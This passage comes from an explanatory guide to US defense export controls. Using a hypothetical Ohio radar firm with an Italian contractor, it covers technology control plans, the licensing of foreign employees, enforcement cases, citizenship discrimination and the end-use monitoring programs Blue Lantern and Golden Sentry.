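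Two American engineers on the same trip may exchange technical data within Italy without exporting it, as long as no foreign person receives it, but they must be careful where they do so. The 2015 DTSA guidelines ask companies to explain how they will protect computers in places such as hotel conference rooms, and to cover Wi-Fi and thumb drives. A partner who hands over a thumb drive to collect one file may also receive files that were not meant to be shared.

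Employees should know the travel rules before they book flights. In the RTX enforcement case, discussed later, employees took laptops containing technical data into proscribed countries.

### Incidents and the end of the project

When someone reports a possible leak, the company should first cut off access and preserve the logs. Deleting a wrongly emailed attachment, as an engineer may instinctively do, can destroy the evidence of what the recipient saw. The export control officer then works out which data was involved, who could read it and whether any authorization covered the transfer. Lawyers and managers decide whether to disclose the matter to DDTC.

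The plan can let staff report problems to their supervisor or require them to report directly to the export control officer. Supervisors are easier to reach, but may have caused the problem or want to protect a deadline. A company that receives no reports for several years should not assume it has had no incidents.

Ohio University requires its plans to include security measures for the period after a project ends, because the data remains controlled. In Italy, the Ohio company would collect the test equipment it had lent and record which documents the contractor will keep. DTSA warns that a company cannot leave a defense article in storage abroad without written approval from the State Department. At home, the company would remove the project's access groups and find the copies of the data on laptops and backup drives. It would keep the logs, which it may need to answer questions about the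 contract years later.

If the Italian contractor relies on one of the ITAR's exemptions for employees of other nationalities, it must give DDTC its security plan and screening records on request, according to the Federal Register.

### A one-page plan for the Italian contract

The Ohio company has 40 American engineers, all of them US persons, and one Indian engineer who works on the airport display. It has an office in Dayton, a test laboratory in Toledo and a single repository in the United States that serves both. DDTC has not authorized the Indian engineer to receive technical data. Its plan might read:

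| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authority | The approved Italian agreement and its provisos. They prevail over this plan. |
| Person in charge | The export control officer in Dayton, with a deputy in Toledo. |
| American engineers | All 40 may read all three sets. Six of them may send files to Italy. |
| Indian engineer | Commercial set only. |
| Italian contractor | Named staff may receive the Italian set through a separate transfer folder. They have no repository accounts. |
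| Dayton | Engineers open the source set only in the radar room, which has a card reader. |
| Toledo | The Indian engineer and all visitors need an escort. Staff cover radar screens before they enter. |
| Repository | One access group for each set. The officer approves every new member. Search results and build servers follow the same limits. |
| Administrators | US persons only. |
| Sending files | A second engineer checks each file against the agreement. The log records its number, date and recipient. |
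| Remote work and travel | No source set outside the radar room without the officer's approval. No company laptop goes to a proscribed country. |
| Briefings | Before a person starts, then twice a year, for all 41 engineers. |
| Checks | Weekly review of refused logins, monthly comparison of groups with the staff list, and a yearly test of the controls. |
| Incidents | Call the officer the same day. Do not delete anything. |
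| Closing | Remove access groups, collect equipment, list what remains in Italy and keep the records for five years after the agreement ends. |

The company chose to let all 40 Americans read the source code because the ITAR allows it and they often help each other. A stricter company would admit only those who work on the radar, so that fewer people could disclose the code by accident. As a compromise, the company lets only six of them send files, so the others are free to work and only six people need training in the details of the agreement.

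### One attempt to open the source code

The Indian engineer notices that aircraft symbols jump across the airport display. The display converts coordinates with a small piece of code, and according to an old note, the radar team wrote the original. The engineer therefore has an ordinary reason to look at the radar program and may not know that it is controlled.

The first step is a search of the repository, and here the search tool shows only the commercial set. If the tool ignored the access groups, its results could include several lines of the source code, and the company would then have released technical data before anyone asked for permission.

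The engineer then follows a link in the old note. The server blocks the file, records the attempt and shows a button for requesting access. The request goes to the export control officer, who denies it after finding no authorization for the engineer. DDTC might license the access, but that would require an application.

A helpful colleague in the radar group offers to share a password. Logging in to the server also requires a code from the colleague's phone, but the colleague could read it out, so the technology would not stop two people determined to cooperate. The company has to rely on its briefing, which will stop the attempt if the colleague remembers that sharing the password is itself a violation.

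Next the colleague suggests looking at the code together. In Dayton, the card reader on the radar room keeps the Indian engineer out. In Toledo, the control depends on an escort noticing an uncovered screen. Neither control would work on a video call between the two sites, because the colleague could share the screen. The plan bans opening the source set outside the radar room, but the colleague could make the call from inside that room. The company could close this gap by blocking screen-sharing on the computers there.

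The colleague might copy the conversion code into an email instead. A filter that looks for the company's export notice would stop the whole file but miss a short excerpt without the notice. A stricter filter could compare outgoing text with the repository, but it would raise more false alarms, and someone would have to read more private messages.

Finally, the colleague could explain how the conversion works. The formula for turning a radar's distance and angle readings into a position on a map is in textbooks, and the ITAR does not control general mathematical principles. But an explanation of how the radar program corrects for jamming would be technical data. The colleague may find it hard to tell the two apart, especially in the middle of a conversation, and no log will record what they said.

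A better solution is for the export control officer to have an American engineer check whether the display's code came from the radar program and whether the company classified it correctly. If the code is controlled, the company has a larger problem than the attempted access, because the Indian engineer has been working with a copy in the commercial set and airports abroad may have received it. If the code is not controlled, the Indian engineer can fix the fault in the display without seeing the radar program.

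The weekly log review then shows that the Indian engineer is also an administrator of an old build server for the display, although the plan reserves that job for US persons. The server once compiled the radar program and still has the source code in a temporary folder. The file records show that nobody has opened the folder since the engineer joined, which suggests that the engineer did not read the code. But the company gave a foreign person a password that could open it, so it may have committed a violation anyway. The officer removes the engineer's access, saves the records and calls the company's lawyers.

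## Giving foreign staff access, in the United States and abroad

The Ohio company needs a license from DDTC before its Indian engineer may read the radar program's source code, because the engineer works for an American employer. DDTC has already approved the Italian contractor to receive the compiled program and its manuals, so the ITAR may let the contractor check a Brazilian engineer who works there and give the engineer access without asking DDTC. The Ohio company would still need a license even if it ran the same checks on its Indian engineer.

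### Licensing an employee of an American company

Permission to work in the United States does not include permission to see technical data. An asylum seeker may be allowed to work while waiting for a decision but remains a foreign person until the government grants asylum and the applicant becomes a "protected individual" under the definition in eCFR's *Foreign person*.

The term "protected individual" in the ITAR comes from the statute that bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status. A company therefore has no reason under the export rules to turn away the people whom that statute protects.

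For everyone else, the company normally applies for a DSP-5, the same form it would use to export a manual to Poland. DDTC used to require a technical assistance agreement (TAA) as well for some employees, but it dropped this "double" licensing as redundant in *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012). One DSP-5 can now cover the data the company gives the Indian engineer, the related training, and the defense services the engineer performs for the company.

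The application would name India as the country of destination, even though the engineer works in Dayton. The company would attach a copy of the engineer's passport and work authorization, a résumé, a job description and a detailed account of the data. It might request access to the coordinate-conversion module and its test files, which are all the engineer needs to repair the airport display. "Radar software" would be too vague. DDTC may return an incomplete application without deciding it.

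The engineer must also sign a nondisclosure agreement that repeats the ITAR's standard clauses and includes DDTC's case number. The engineer promises in the agreement to report any controlled data received by accident. The company keeps the signed copy and its written procedures for preventing unauthorized access.

The license lasts four years or until the engineer's authorized stay ends, whichever comes first. It remains valid if the engineer renews the work authorization without a gap. A manager who learns of a visa problem therefore needs to tell the export control officer as well as the personnel department. If the job will outlast the license, the company should apply for a new one at least 60 days before the current one expires.

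The DSP-5 does not by itself let the engineer join calls with the Italians. According to DDTC, a company's agreement with a foreign party must list the nationality of any foreign employee who will deal with that party directly. The Ohio company would therefore have to add India to the Italian agreement, though the engineer would not need to sign it. The company must also tell the Italians about the engineer's status before the first conversation. If the engineer will work with another American firm, one of the two companies has to take responsibility for any further approval.

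An employee can live abroad and still qualify for a DSP-5, as long as only the American company pays, insures, promotes and can dismiss that person. A programmer on loan from an Indian firm would not qualify. For classified data, the company uses a DSP-85 instead, and both sides sign a DSP-83, which certifies that the data will not be transferred onward.

### Which citizenships count

The company also has to ask about an employee's former citizenships, because they count under the ITAR. Former permanent residencies do not count, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, which applies the same rule to releases abroad.

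Under the EAR, only the country of a foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. A company needs a license to share technology or source code with that person only if it would need one to send the same technology or code to that country, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports Licensing Guidelines Foreign Persons*.

| Employee | Countries under the ITAR | Country under the EAR | Countries under State's 2022 proposal |
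|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with no other status | India | India | India |
| Australian who gave up Chinese citizenship | Australia and China | Australia | Australia |
| Lebanese citizen who later also became French | Lebanon and France | France | Lebanon and France |
| British citizen who later became a permanent resident of Singapore | Britain and Singapore | Singapore | Britain and Singapore |

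The second row shows the harshest effect of the ITAR's rule. If someone left China as a child and became an Australian citizen 30 years ago, DDTC still treats the application as involving China, and it generally denies such applications.

In February 2022, the State Department proposed to count only the citizenships and permanent residencies that a person currently holds. It had included former ones in 2016, but experience had led it to decide this was unnecessary. It said that a former citizenship should not "automatically" turn a release into an export to that country, and that the change would let more people take part in defense work. It could not estimate how many fewer licenses would be needed.

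State has not adopted the proposal. *Trump Administration Publishes List of Planned ITAR Changes* (Stagg, 2025) reports that in September 2025 State planned to issue the change within 12 months as an interim final rule, which can take effect while the department still considers comments, but it did not do so. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Imports Exports Among Topics of Upcoming Trade Related Rules*, a summary of the 2026 regulatory agendas, lists the final rule as a long-term action, which agencies expect to take more than a year. Legal 500's list of the definitions that State proposed to change in October 2026 does not include this one. A company that stopped asking about former citizenships in 2022 because it expected the rule to pass has been making some incorrect licensing decisions since then.

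### A foreign partner's employees

The Italian contractor employs a software tester who is a citizen of both France and Italy, and an engineer who is a citizen only of Brazil. In export terms, the tester is a **dual national**, someone who holds the employer's nationality and at least one other. The engineer is a **third-country national**, someone who does not hold the employer's nationality. Giving either of them technical data is a deemed reexport.

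The ITAR's main relief is § 126.18, reproduced in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. It contains two exemptions that the contractor might use:

| | Paragraph (d) | Paragraphs (a) to (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Only NATO and EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland | Any, subject to a clearance or screening |
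| What the employee may receive | Unclassified defense articles, technical data and defense services | Unclassified defense articles and technical data |
| Where | In those countries or the United States | In the country where the employer operates |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Needed unless the employer is a party to the agreement or an approved sublicensee | Needed if the employer relies on screening |
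| Hardware | The employee may not receive any permanently | No separate limit |

Under either exemption, an employee may receive only what the employer is allowed to have. The agreement excludes the radar program's source code, so the contractor cannot show it to anyone.

**The French-Italian tester** qualifies under paragraph (d) if the tester holds no other citizenship and is a regular employee. The contractor signed the agreement with the Ohio company, so the tester doesn't need a separate nondisclosure agreement. The tester may read the manuals in Italy or attend a training course in Ohio. The tester may also use the radar test equipment at work, as long as the contractor does not give it to the tester to keep.

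**The Brazilian engineer** cannot use paragraph (d), because Brazil is not on its list. The contractor would have to rely on paragraph (a), which applies where the employer cannot implement paragraph (d) "because of applicable domestic laws." A privacy or antidiscrimination law could prevent an employer from implementing paragraph (d), which requires it to find out its employees' nationalities and act on them. If no such law stands in the way, the text gives little support for using paragraph (a) merely because an employee's country is not on the list.

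DDTC's *Guidelines for Implementing New Dual National/Third-Country National Policy for Agreements* (2011), which use some older section numbers, describe the route more permissively. Under the guidelines, a partner that vets its own employees bases its decision on their contacts, and country of origin is not a determining factor. But the guidelines do not override the regulation, so the Ohio company should either get the contractor's written explanation of the legal obstacle or ask DDTC to add Brazilian employees to the agreement.

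Suppose an Italian law does prevent the contractor from using paragraph (d). It then needs effective procedures to keep the material from being diverted, and can satisfy this duty in two ways. If the Brazilian holds a security clearance from the Italian government, that is enough. Otherwise the contractor must screen the engineer for "substantive contacts" with the countries in § 126.1, the ITAR's list of proscribed countries. These include:

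- regular travel there, or a home there
- recent or continuing contact with the country's agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships with people from the country
- a salary or other continuing payments from the country
- continued allegiance to the country, or other acts that suggest a risk of diversion

The Brazilian engineer reports no such contacts. The contractor records the answers, has the engineer sign a nondisclosure agreement and allows access to the manuals in Italy. It keeps the screening records for five years and maintains a security plan that describes how it screens. DDTC can ask for both the records and the plan.

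The current text is unclear about whether the employer or the employee signs the nondisclosure agreement. State's 2022 proposal would specify the employee, and DDTC's 2011 guidelines already require the employee's signature, so the engineer should sign.

The exemption is less useful if the Ohio company wants to train the engineer, because paragraph (a) mentions technical data but not defense services and covers only transfers in Italy. The company should get approval that covers the engineer's Brazilian nationality before offering the engineer a place on the course in Ohio.

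#### When the screening finds something

Now suppose the Brazilian spends every summer with a business partner in Shanghai. Contacts of this kind with people from China and certain other proscribed countries create a presumption of risk, which only DDTC can set aside. The contractor can ask DDTC to decide in one of two ways:

1. The Ohio company can request access for the engineer under the Italian agreement. Approval would cover that agreement only.
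2. The contractor can write to DDTC about the engineer directly, if it has done the screening but cannot judge the risk. It sends a passport copy, a résumé, a job description and an account of the contacts. Approval would then cover the engineer's part in future agreements too.

The screening criteria also depend on whether DDTC or the contractor vets the employee. When DDTC vets employees under an agreement, it considers their country of birth as well as their citizenship. A Brazilian born in China who has no remaining ties there could therefore pass the contractor's screening easily but face harder questions from DDTC. DDTC generally refuses third-country nationals from the most restricted countries, but it will consider individually named dual nationals from those countries if their primary nationality is elsewhere.

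Contractors need to update their screening questions when the list of countries changes. A contractor whose questionnaire predates Syria's removal from the list might still report an employee to DDTC for visiting grandparents in Damascus.

#### Agency staff and classified material

The contractor may hire some of its engineers through a staffing agency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, these engineers can qualify as regular employees if they have a long-term contract and work full time, only for the contractor, at its facilities and under its direction. They must also sign nondisclosure certifications. The agency can have no role in the work beyond supplying the engineers, and no access to controlled technology without a license.

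An agency programmer who works from home would probably fail the test, because home is not the contractor's facility. State first proposed changing the definition in 2021, and commenters criticized its plan to distinguish contract workers by the length of their employment. Stagg reports that in 2025 State was planning a new proposal that would allow remote work. Until the definition changes, the contractor should have DDTC vet a foreign programmer who works from home.

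Unlike the two exemptions in the table, paragraph (e) covers classified material, but only for Australian and British citizens who are also nationals of another country. They must work for an Australian or British body that qualifies for the license-free trade described earlier, or qualify themselves. They also need a clearance equivalent to SECRET or higher, and must be in Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States, or serving in the armed forces of one of them. The Italian contractor cannot use this exemption. State modified it in December 2025, according to Perkins Coie's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense And Sensitive Technology Trade With Australia* (2026).

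These checks take time even when they find nothing. The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that 10,000 organizations would each spend ten hours on the required plans, records and nondisclosure agreements. That seems low for a contractor with several hundred employees, especially since the notice describes screening "all" of them.

### Three failures

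#### John Roth

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force research project without a license. Roth was working with a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, on devices that use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a drone's wings. He also took project material on a trip to China in 2006, although the university's export control officer had warned him that the rules applied.

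In 2008 a federal jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defense articles and services without a license. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he knew the material was on the Munitions List. The appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

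An American professor invited the students to work with the data, and they did not deceive anyone to get it. The person responsible for stopping him could only give advice. A university that wants to prevent this needs to control access to the project's files itself, instead of leaving it to the lead researcher.

#### FLIR

FLIR Systems, an Oregon company that makes thermal cameras, settled with the State Department for $30 million in April 2018. The department alleged that FLIR had let dual and third-country national employees receive technical data and defense services without authorization. Some were nationals of Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, China or Cuba. The department suspended half the penalty on condition that FLIR spent the money on compliance, and required the company to hire an outside compliance officer.

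The $30 million also covered breaches of license conditions and poor records, in addition to the employee violations. Still, the case shows that a company cannot treat its foreign subsidiaries as part of a single trusted workforce. A subsidiary abroad is a foreign person even when the technical data comes from its American parent, and the nationality of each employee matters.

#### Precision Castparts

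Precision Castparts, another Oregon manufacturer, inherited some of its export control violations when it bought Mold Masters. Volkov Law Group's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations* reports that Mold Masters gave foreign employees technical data on tools and wax patterns for casting gas turbine blades. The data related to parts for advanced fighter aircraft.

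The employees came from countries including Mexico, Honduras, Bhutan, Peru and Burundi, and all could lawfully work in the United States. Mold Masters had not checked whether they could also receive technical data. Its records were so poor that it was hard to establish what the employees had seen.

The releases ran from July 2017 to April 2019, continuing after the purchase. Precision Castparts found them in a compliance review and disclosed them in October 2019. DDTC charged 24 violations, and US officials concluded that some of the exports could have harmed national security. In the 2024 settlement, the company agreed to pay $3 million, of which DDTC suspended $1 million for compliance work. It also agreed to three years of oversight, with an internal compliance officer, regular audits and automated export controls.

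Volkov Law Group does not report that any employee passed the data on. The government can treat the release itself as the harm, because a company cannot make an employee forget what they have learned. A simple check when Mold Masters hired people or assigned them to a project would have shown which ones needed a license.

### Refusing to hire lawful workers

A company that hires only US citizens to avoid these penalties can violate the federal ban on discrimination by citizenship status or national origin. In a footnote to its 2012 guidance, DDTC points to that ban and says the ITAR imposes no requirements on whom a company recruits, hires, promotes or keeps. Export Law Blog called the footnote "oddly vague." The footnote does not explain what an employer may ask a job applicant.

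In April 2023, the Justice Department gave employers more specific guidance, explaining that the export rules do not require or authorize a company to reserve jobs for citizens, and that refugees, people with asylum and permanent residents need no export license. An employer should check a worker's export status separately from the permission-to-work check that every new employee in the United States must pass. In the permission-to-work check, workers choose which acceptable documents to show, and an employer may not insist on a particular one.

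General Motors had combined the two checks. According to the Justice Department, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, supposedly to comply with export rules. But a permanent resident is a US person, so the passport was irrelevant to whether the company needed a license. The requirement could also exclude people who were allowed to work, such as someone who had let a passport expire after settling in the United States. In the 2023 settlement, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two checks and train its staff.

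The penalty was about an eighth of what Precision Castparts agreed to pay, so some employers may risk discrimination rather than an export violation. Enforcement has also been uneven. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to hire them because of their status. The department dropped the case in February 2025, although the law that protects those workers had not changed.

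The Ohio company can avoid both errors by asking everyone who will need access to technical data, "Are you a US citizen or national, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum?" Anyone who answers yes needs no license. The company asks about other citizenships only if the answer is no, because they affect the application only in that case.

The ban on citizenship discrimination generally does not cover applicants with work visas, so a company may be able to lawfully reject one rather than wait for an export license. But applying for licenses for French engineers while rejecting every Indian engineer could be discrimination by national origin. A few jobs require citizenship, for example under a government contract that involves classified work. The company should be able to name the law or contract that imposes the requirement.

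### Nationality, conduct and contacts

Supporters of using nationality as a sign of risk point out that a government often has power over its citizens that a foreign company cannot see. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work. Officials can also threaten an engineer's parents or refuse to renew a passport. Even a loyal engineer with no history of suspicious behavior can face this pressure.

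Nationality is also easier to check than conduct. An employer can read a passport in a minute, but an interview about an employee's contacts depends on honest answers. The Italian contractor also has a reason to accept a doubtful answer if the Brazilian is its only expert on a radar fault.

Even a real difference in risk can be a poor reason to exclude a whole group. Suppose one in 1,000 employees from a certain country would pass on technical data, compared with one in 5,000 from elsewhere. Employees from that country would be five times as likely to leak data, but a company that excluded them all would turn away 999 harmless people for each one it stopped, and would still miss leaks by everyone else. The same problem arises whenever the behavior is rare.

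A nationality rule also misses people whom the ITAR counts as American. Roth was a US citizen, so checking his nationality would not have prevented his crime. His conduct was a much better warning, because he ignored the export control officer's advice and then traveled to a proscribed country with project material.

Judging employees by their contacts can still screen them indirectly by nationality, because immigrants are more likely than others to have family abroad. The list of contacts in § 126.18 includes "nationals of such countries," so a Brazilian who calls her mother in Shanghai every week has a recent and continuing contact of the kind listed. A contractor could reduce this problem by asking all employees the same questions and by giving more weight to payments, business deals and secrecy than to ordinary family ties.

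The case for counting former citizenships is the weakest. Someone who gave up Chinese citizenship may still have relatives in China, but screening for contacts would identify those relatives more directly. If no ties remain, the former citizenship adds little information. The State Department has considered the rule unnecessary since at least 2022, and its exemption for foreign partners already allows access on the basis of contacts. Under the present rules, an Italian contractor that met the conditions of paragraph (a) could clear a former Chinese citizen after an interview, while the Ohio company would need a license to show the same manual to the same person in Dayton.

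Current nationality is a better reason to start a review, because the country can still make legal demands on the person, but it should not decide the result. DDTC would learn more about the Indian engineer from what the engineer needs to see, any outside employers, and past handling of restricted files. The attempt to open the radar source code would count little against the engineer, who asked for permission when the server refused access. The colleague who offered to share a password is a US citizen and would not appear in the application.

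## Checking what happens after delivery

The US government runs two programs to check whether foreign recipients use and protect American arms as they promised. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers commercial exports, so it would apply to the Ohio company's support contract in Italy. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program covers government-to-government sales. Both carry out section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, which calls, as far as practicable, for "reasonable assurance" that recipients follow US rules on use, transfer and security.

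| | Blue Lantern | Golden Sentry, routine | Golden Sentry, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Commercial exports under the ITAR | Most government-to-government transfers | Items the Pentagon considers especially sensitive |
| What starts a check | A warning sign, a referral or a match with a watch list | A quarterly deadline | A yearly deadline |
| Who carries it out | Usually embassy staff, at DDTC's request | Military staff at the embassy | Military staff at the embassy |
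| What they inspect | The foreign party, the order, and the receipt and use of the goods | Whatever they can see during other visits | Serial numbers and storage security |
| Who handles a bad result | DDTC | State's arms transfer office | State's arms transfer office |

### Blue Lantern

Blue Lantern checks can cover technical data and services as well as hardware, under § 120.17 of the ITAR, reproduced in the State Department's *End-use monitoring*. According to *Export Controls* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), DDTC may select a case for checking because an analyst notices something odd about the buyer, the item or the shipping route, because a licensing officer or another agency raises a concern, or because a name in the application matches DDTC's watch list.

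DDTC can order a check before it grants a license to confirm that the buyer exists and ordered the goods. It can also order one after shipment to confirm that the right party received the goods and is using them as the license allows. Checks between approval and shipment are rare.

If DDTC had doubts about the Italian contractor, it would send a cable with its questions to the US embassy in Rome. Embassy staff might write to the Italian government or visit the contractor. DDTC recommends visits, especially to unfamiliar firms, because staff can learn things about security and stock-keeping that a letter or phone call may not reveal. The embassy would then report back, and DDTC would close the case as favorable or unfavorable.

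After an unfavorable check on an application, DDTC can deny the license, return the application or add provisos. It can suspend or revoke a license it has already issued. It also updates the watch list and can refer the case to its own compliance office or to law enforcement.

In 2019, State began checking foreign defense companies acquired by other foreign companies. Officials look at the company's management and security instead of a particular shipment. If a Chinese investor bought the Italian contractor, this check would be more useful than confirming that the last delivery arrived. State had done about 50 of these checks by the time of the audit.

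### What the Blue Lantern figures show

In fiscal year 2025, State began checks on more than 390 licenses or applications in 82 countries, up from 292 the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of State's annual report. It closed more than 350 cases, 27 percent of them as unfavorable. The watch list had grown to about 295,000 names.

The most common reason for an unfavorable result was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 29 cases, officials had derogatory information about the party or considered it unreliable. They could not confirm the order or delivery in 20 cases or the party's existence in nine, and they found a lack of secure storage in five. These figures add up to more than the number of unfavorable cases, so some cases probably had more than one problem.

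| Region | Share of checks begun, 2025 | Unfavorable, 2025 | Unfavorable, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37% | 22% | 41% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 37% | 23% | 36% |
| Western Hemisphere | 10% | 17% | 14% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 7% | 10% | 40% |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 5% | 33% | 55% |
| South and Central Asia | 4% | 50% | 17% |

The regional rates vary widely partly because some rest on very few cases. South and Central Asia's 4 percent share amounts to about 16 new checks, so a few bad results could triple the region's rate even if its companies behaved much as before.

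In fiscal year 2021, State began Blue Lantern checks on 281 of 19,125 authorizations and requests, or about 1.5 percent. Its 390 checks in 2025 covered a similar share if it handled about 25,000 licenses that year, as it did in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) puts the value of commercial authorizations in fiscal year 2025 at $226.8 billion.

The 27 percent figure does not measure how often recipients misuse exports. DDTC picks cases that already look suspicious, so its results should be worse than average, and many checks take place before anything has shipped. An unfavorable result also seldom means that officials found a diversion. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that only four of the 123 unfavorable cases in fiscal year 2024 involved an unauthorized reexport or retransfer. Diversion could still be more common than these figures indicate,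 because a careful smuggler would try to avoid the warning signs that prompt a check.

The trend over time is also a poor measure of recipients' reliability. The share of checks with unfavorable results was above 40 percent in 2019, then 30 percent in 2021 and 36 percent in 2024. Recipients may have become more reliable by 2025, or DDTC may have checked more parties that turned out to be harmless.

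To estimate the overall diversion rate, State would have to check some licenses at random. If it checked 400 and found no diversion, it could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.75 percent, assuming its staff would have recognized any diversion. But random checks would take staff time away from suspicious cases.

Blue Lantern also produces few leads for enforcement. GAO found that State conducted 4,361 checks in fiscal years 2013 through 2021 and referred 85 unfavorable results to its compliance office. Over the same period, companies and other parties made 8,547 voluntary disclosures, about 100 for each referral, which shows that State learns about violations mainly from the people who commit them. The comparison understates the program's value, because a check that stops a bad license prevents a violation.

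GAO also asked how many of the potential violations involved defense services, which make up most of the Italian contract. State could not readily answer because its database did not sort cases by that category and it lacked the staff to review them by hand. State agreed to improve its records and was building an online form for disclosures, but it objected to how GAO had described its data.

### Golden Sentry

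A government that buys arms from the US government agrees to let American officials observe how it uses them. It also promises to use them only for their intended purpose, to protect them about as well as the United States would, and not to pass them on without consent. *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)* of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's sales manual sets out how officials check compliance.

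For **routine monitoring**, military staff at the embassy must record at least one observation each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. On one visit that GAO's auditors joined, staff filled in a form after watching a partner's mechanics service American helicopters. In another country, an official noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested that country's army had given them to an unauthorized unit.

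**Enhanced monitoring** is much closer to an audit. Every year, staff check designated items by serial number and inspect the buildings that hold them. When counting missiles, they may also check the container seals and, if one is broken, examine the missile for tampering. The US military must certify a storage site before the items arrive. For some sales, the Pentagon also requires electronic monitoring or keeps the items in American custody, at the buyer's expense.

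In May 2026, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency tightened the process for choosing these items. Its *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) requires a general, an admiral or a senior civilian to sign each recommendation from a military service. The service must consider three dangers: the loss of critical program information, the compromise of built-in encryption, and the theft of portable weapons that terrorists could use. The first two can involve software, but the staff still count the equipment that contains it.

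Trusted partners do some of the checking themselves. NATO members, Australia and New Zealand assess their own stocks of American encryption equipment, while US personnel generally do it in other countries.

If staff suspect a violation, they must report it to the State Department, and the Pentagon can send a team to investigate. A country that substantially violates its agreement can lose access to American arms until the president finds that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it won't happen again. The president can keep sales going by certifying that a cutoff would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution finding a substantial violation.

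### What auditors found

GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) found that State often failed to follow up on the problems that Golden Sentry uncovered. The auditors reviewed how the two departments handled incidents from January 2019 through February 2025. They examined 12 incidents closely, interviewed military staff at 10 embassies and visited five countries.

By February 2025, the Pentagon's tracker listed 158 potential violations:

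| Status in the tracker | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Open | 53 |
| Closed, with a clear finding | 32 |
| Closed, without a clear finding | 73 |

State had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. In one closed case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, but the State official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated. A report that a terrorist organization had received an American military vehicle was still open after five years, and another official did not remember it.

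While the 12 selected incidents were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. Some incidents may have been as minor as a storage door with the wrong lock, so State should not necessarily have stopped every sale. But officials deciding on a new sale could not easily tell which incidents were serious.

State reported three violations to Congress during the period. The law requires a report when a substantial violation "may have occurred," but officials told GAO that they usually considered reporting only after confirming one. For most of the other incidents, they could not produce a record of considering whether a report was required.

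Golden Sentry also has difficulty detecting misuse. GAO found in 2022 that the program's checks were not designed to reveal whether a partner used its arms for an unauthorized purpose. An inventory can account for every rifle even if soldiers used them against protesters the day before. At least 12 of the 158 incidents came to light through the news or social media.

In 2025, State agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, which included setting deadlines for investigations and recording their results. The Pentagon said it was working with State on a study of whether Golden Sentry can detect misuse. It had earlier rejected a recommendation to write clearer rules for tracking incidents because it believed it already had them. In August 2026, the Pentagon closed several audit recommendations by clarifying its manual, but the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Chapter 8 End Use Monitoring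 Administrative and Clarification Updates* (2026) describes the changes as administrative. These changes could not fix State's investigations. Mondaq reports that an executive order of February 2026 called for a group to coordinate end-use monitoring.

The Commerce Department has had similar trouble with its own checks. A May audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that inspectors had not submitted evidence to their supervisors for review and that unfavorable checks did not always lead to an investigation.

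#### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine made both programs harder to run. The State Department suspended routine Blue Lantern checks there after Russia's 2022 invasion and consulted the Ukrainian embassy in Washington instead, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Limited site visits resumed in fiscal year 2023.

The Pentagon supplied most of the weapons, but its staff could not safely reach many storage sites. In 2022, the Pentagon began letting partners in hostile environments do their own inventories and report the results. According to The Intercept (2025), the Pentagon's inspector general criticized the early tracking of sensitive items, but later reviews found marked improvement as the United States added staff, expanded enhanced monitoring and raised compliance rates.

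The improvement shows that monitoring can work even during a war if the government pays for enough staff and the partner wants to cooperate. But an inventory by Ukrainian soldiers is weaker evidence than one by American inspectors, because a unit that had lost or sold a missile would be reporting on itself. A higher compliance rate means that more inventories were done on time, but it doesn't prove that nothing went missing.

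### Checking software and data

An inspector can detect the theft of a missile because its container is empty, but copying the Ohio company's radar program leaves the original in place, so the next inspection will find nothing wrong. The same is true of the manuals and of AI model weights.

State does not publish enough to show how often it tries to inspect such things. It asked GAO to leave out of the public audit whether any Blue Lantern checks had focused on services rather than hardware. The methods a government or supplier could use are fairly clear, however, and each misses something:

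| Method | What it could show in Italy | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The approved version runs on the approved radar, in a locked room | A copy on a computer elsewhere |
| Access logs | Who opened or exported files on the contractor's server | Photographs of a screen, or copying from a backup that keeps no log |
| Marked copies | Which recipient's copy turned up in the wrong place | Any copy that never turns up |
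| Activation codes | How many machines have asked for permission to run the program | Machines on which someone has disabled the check |
| Updates and support | Requests that do not fit the approved use | A user who needs no help |

These checks can prove a violation but cannot rule one out. A single copy of the program at the unapproved firm in Turin would be enough to show a retransfer, but if embassy staff found nothing, they would know only that there was no copy in the places they had searched.

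**Site visits.** An embassy official may not be able to tell one version of a radar program from another. The Ohio company could supply a cryptographic hash of each approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The official could then confirm in a few minutes that the contractor was running the approved version. The official could also ask the contractor's engineers how they handle bug reports and who else helps them, since an honest employee may mention the firm in Turin without realizing that this is a problem.

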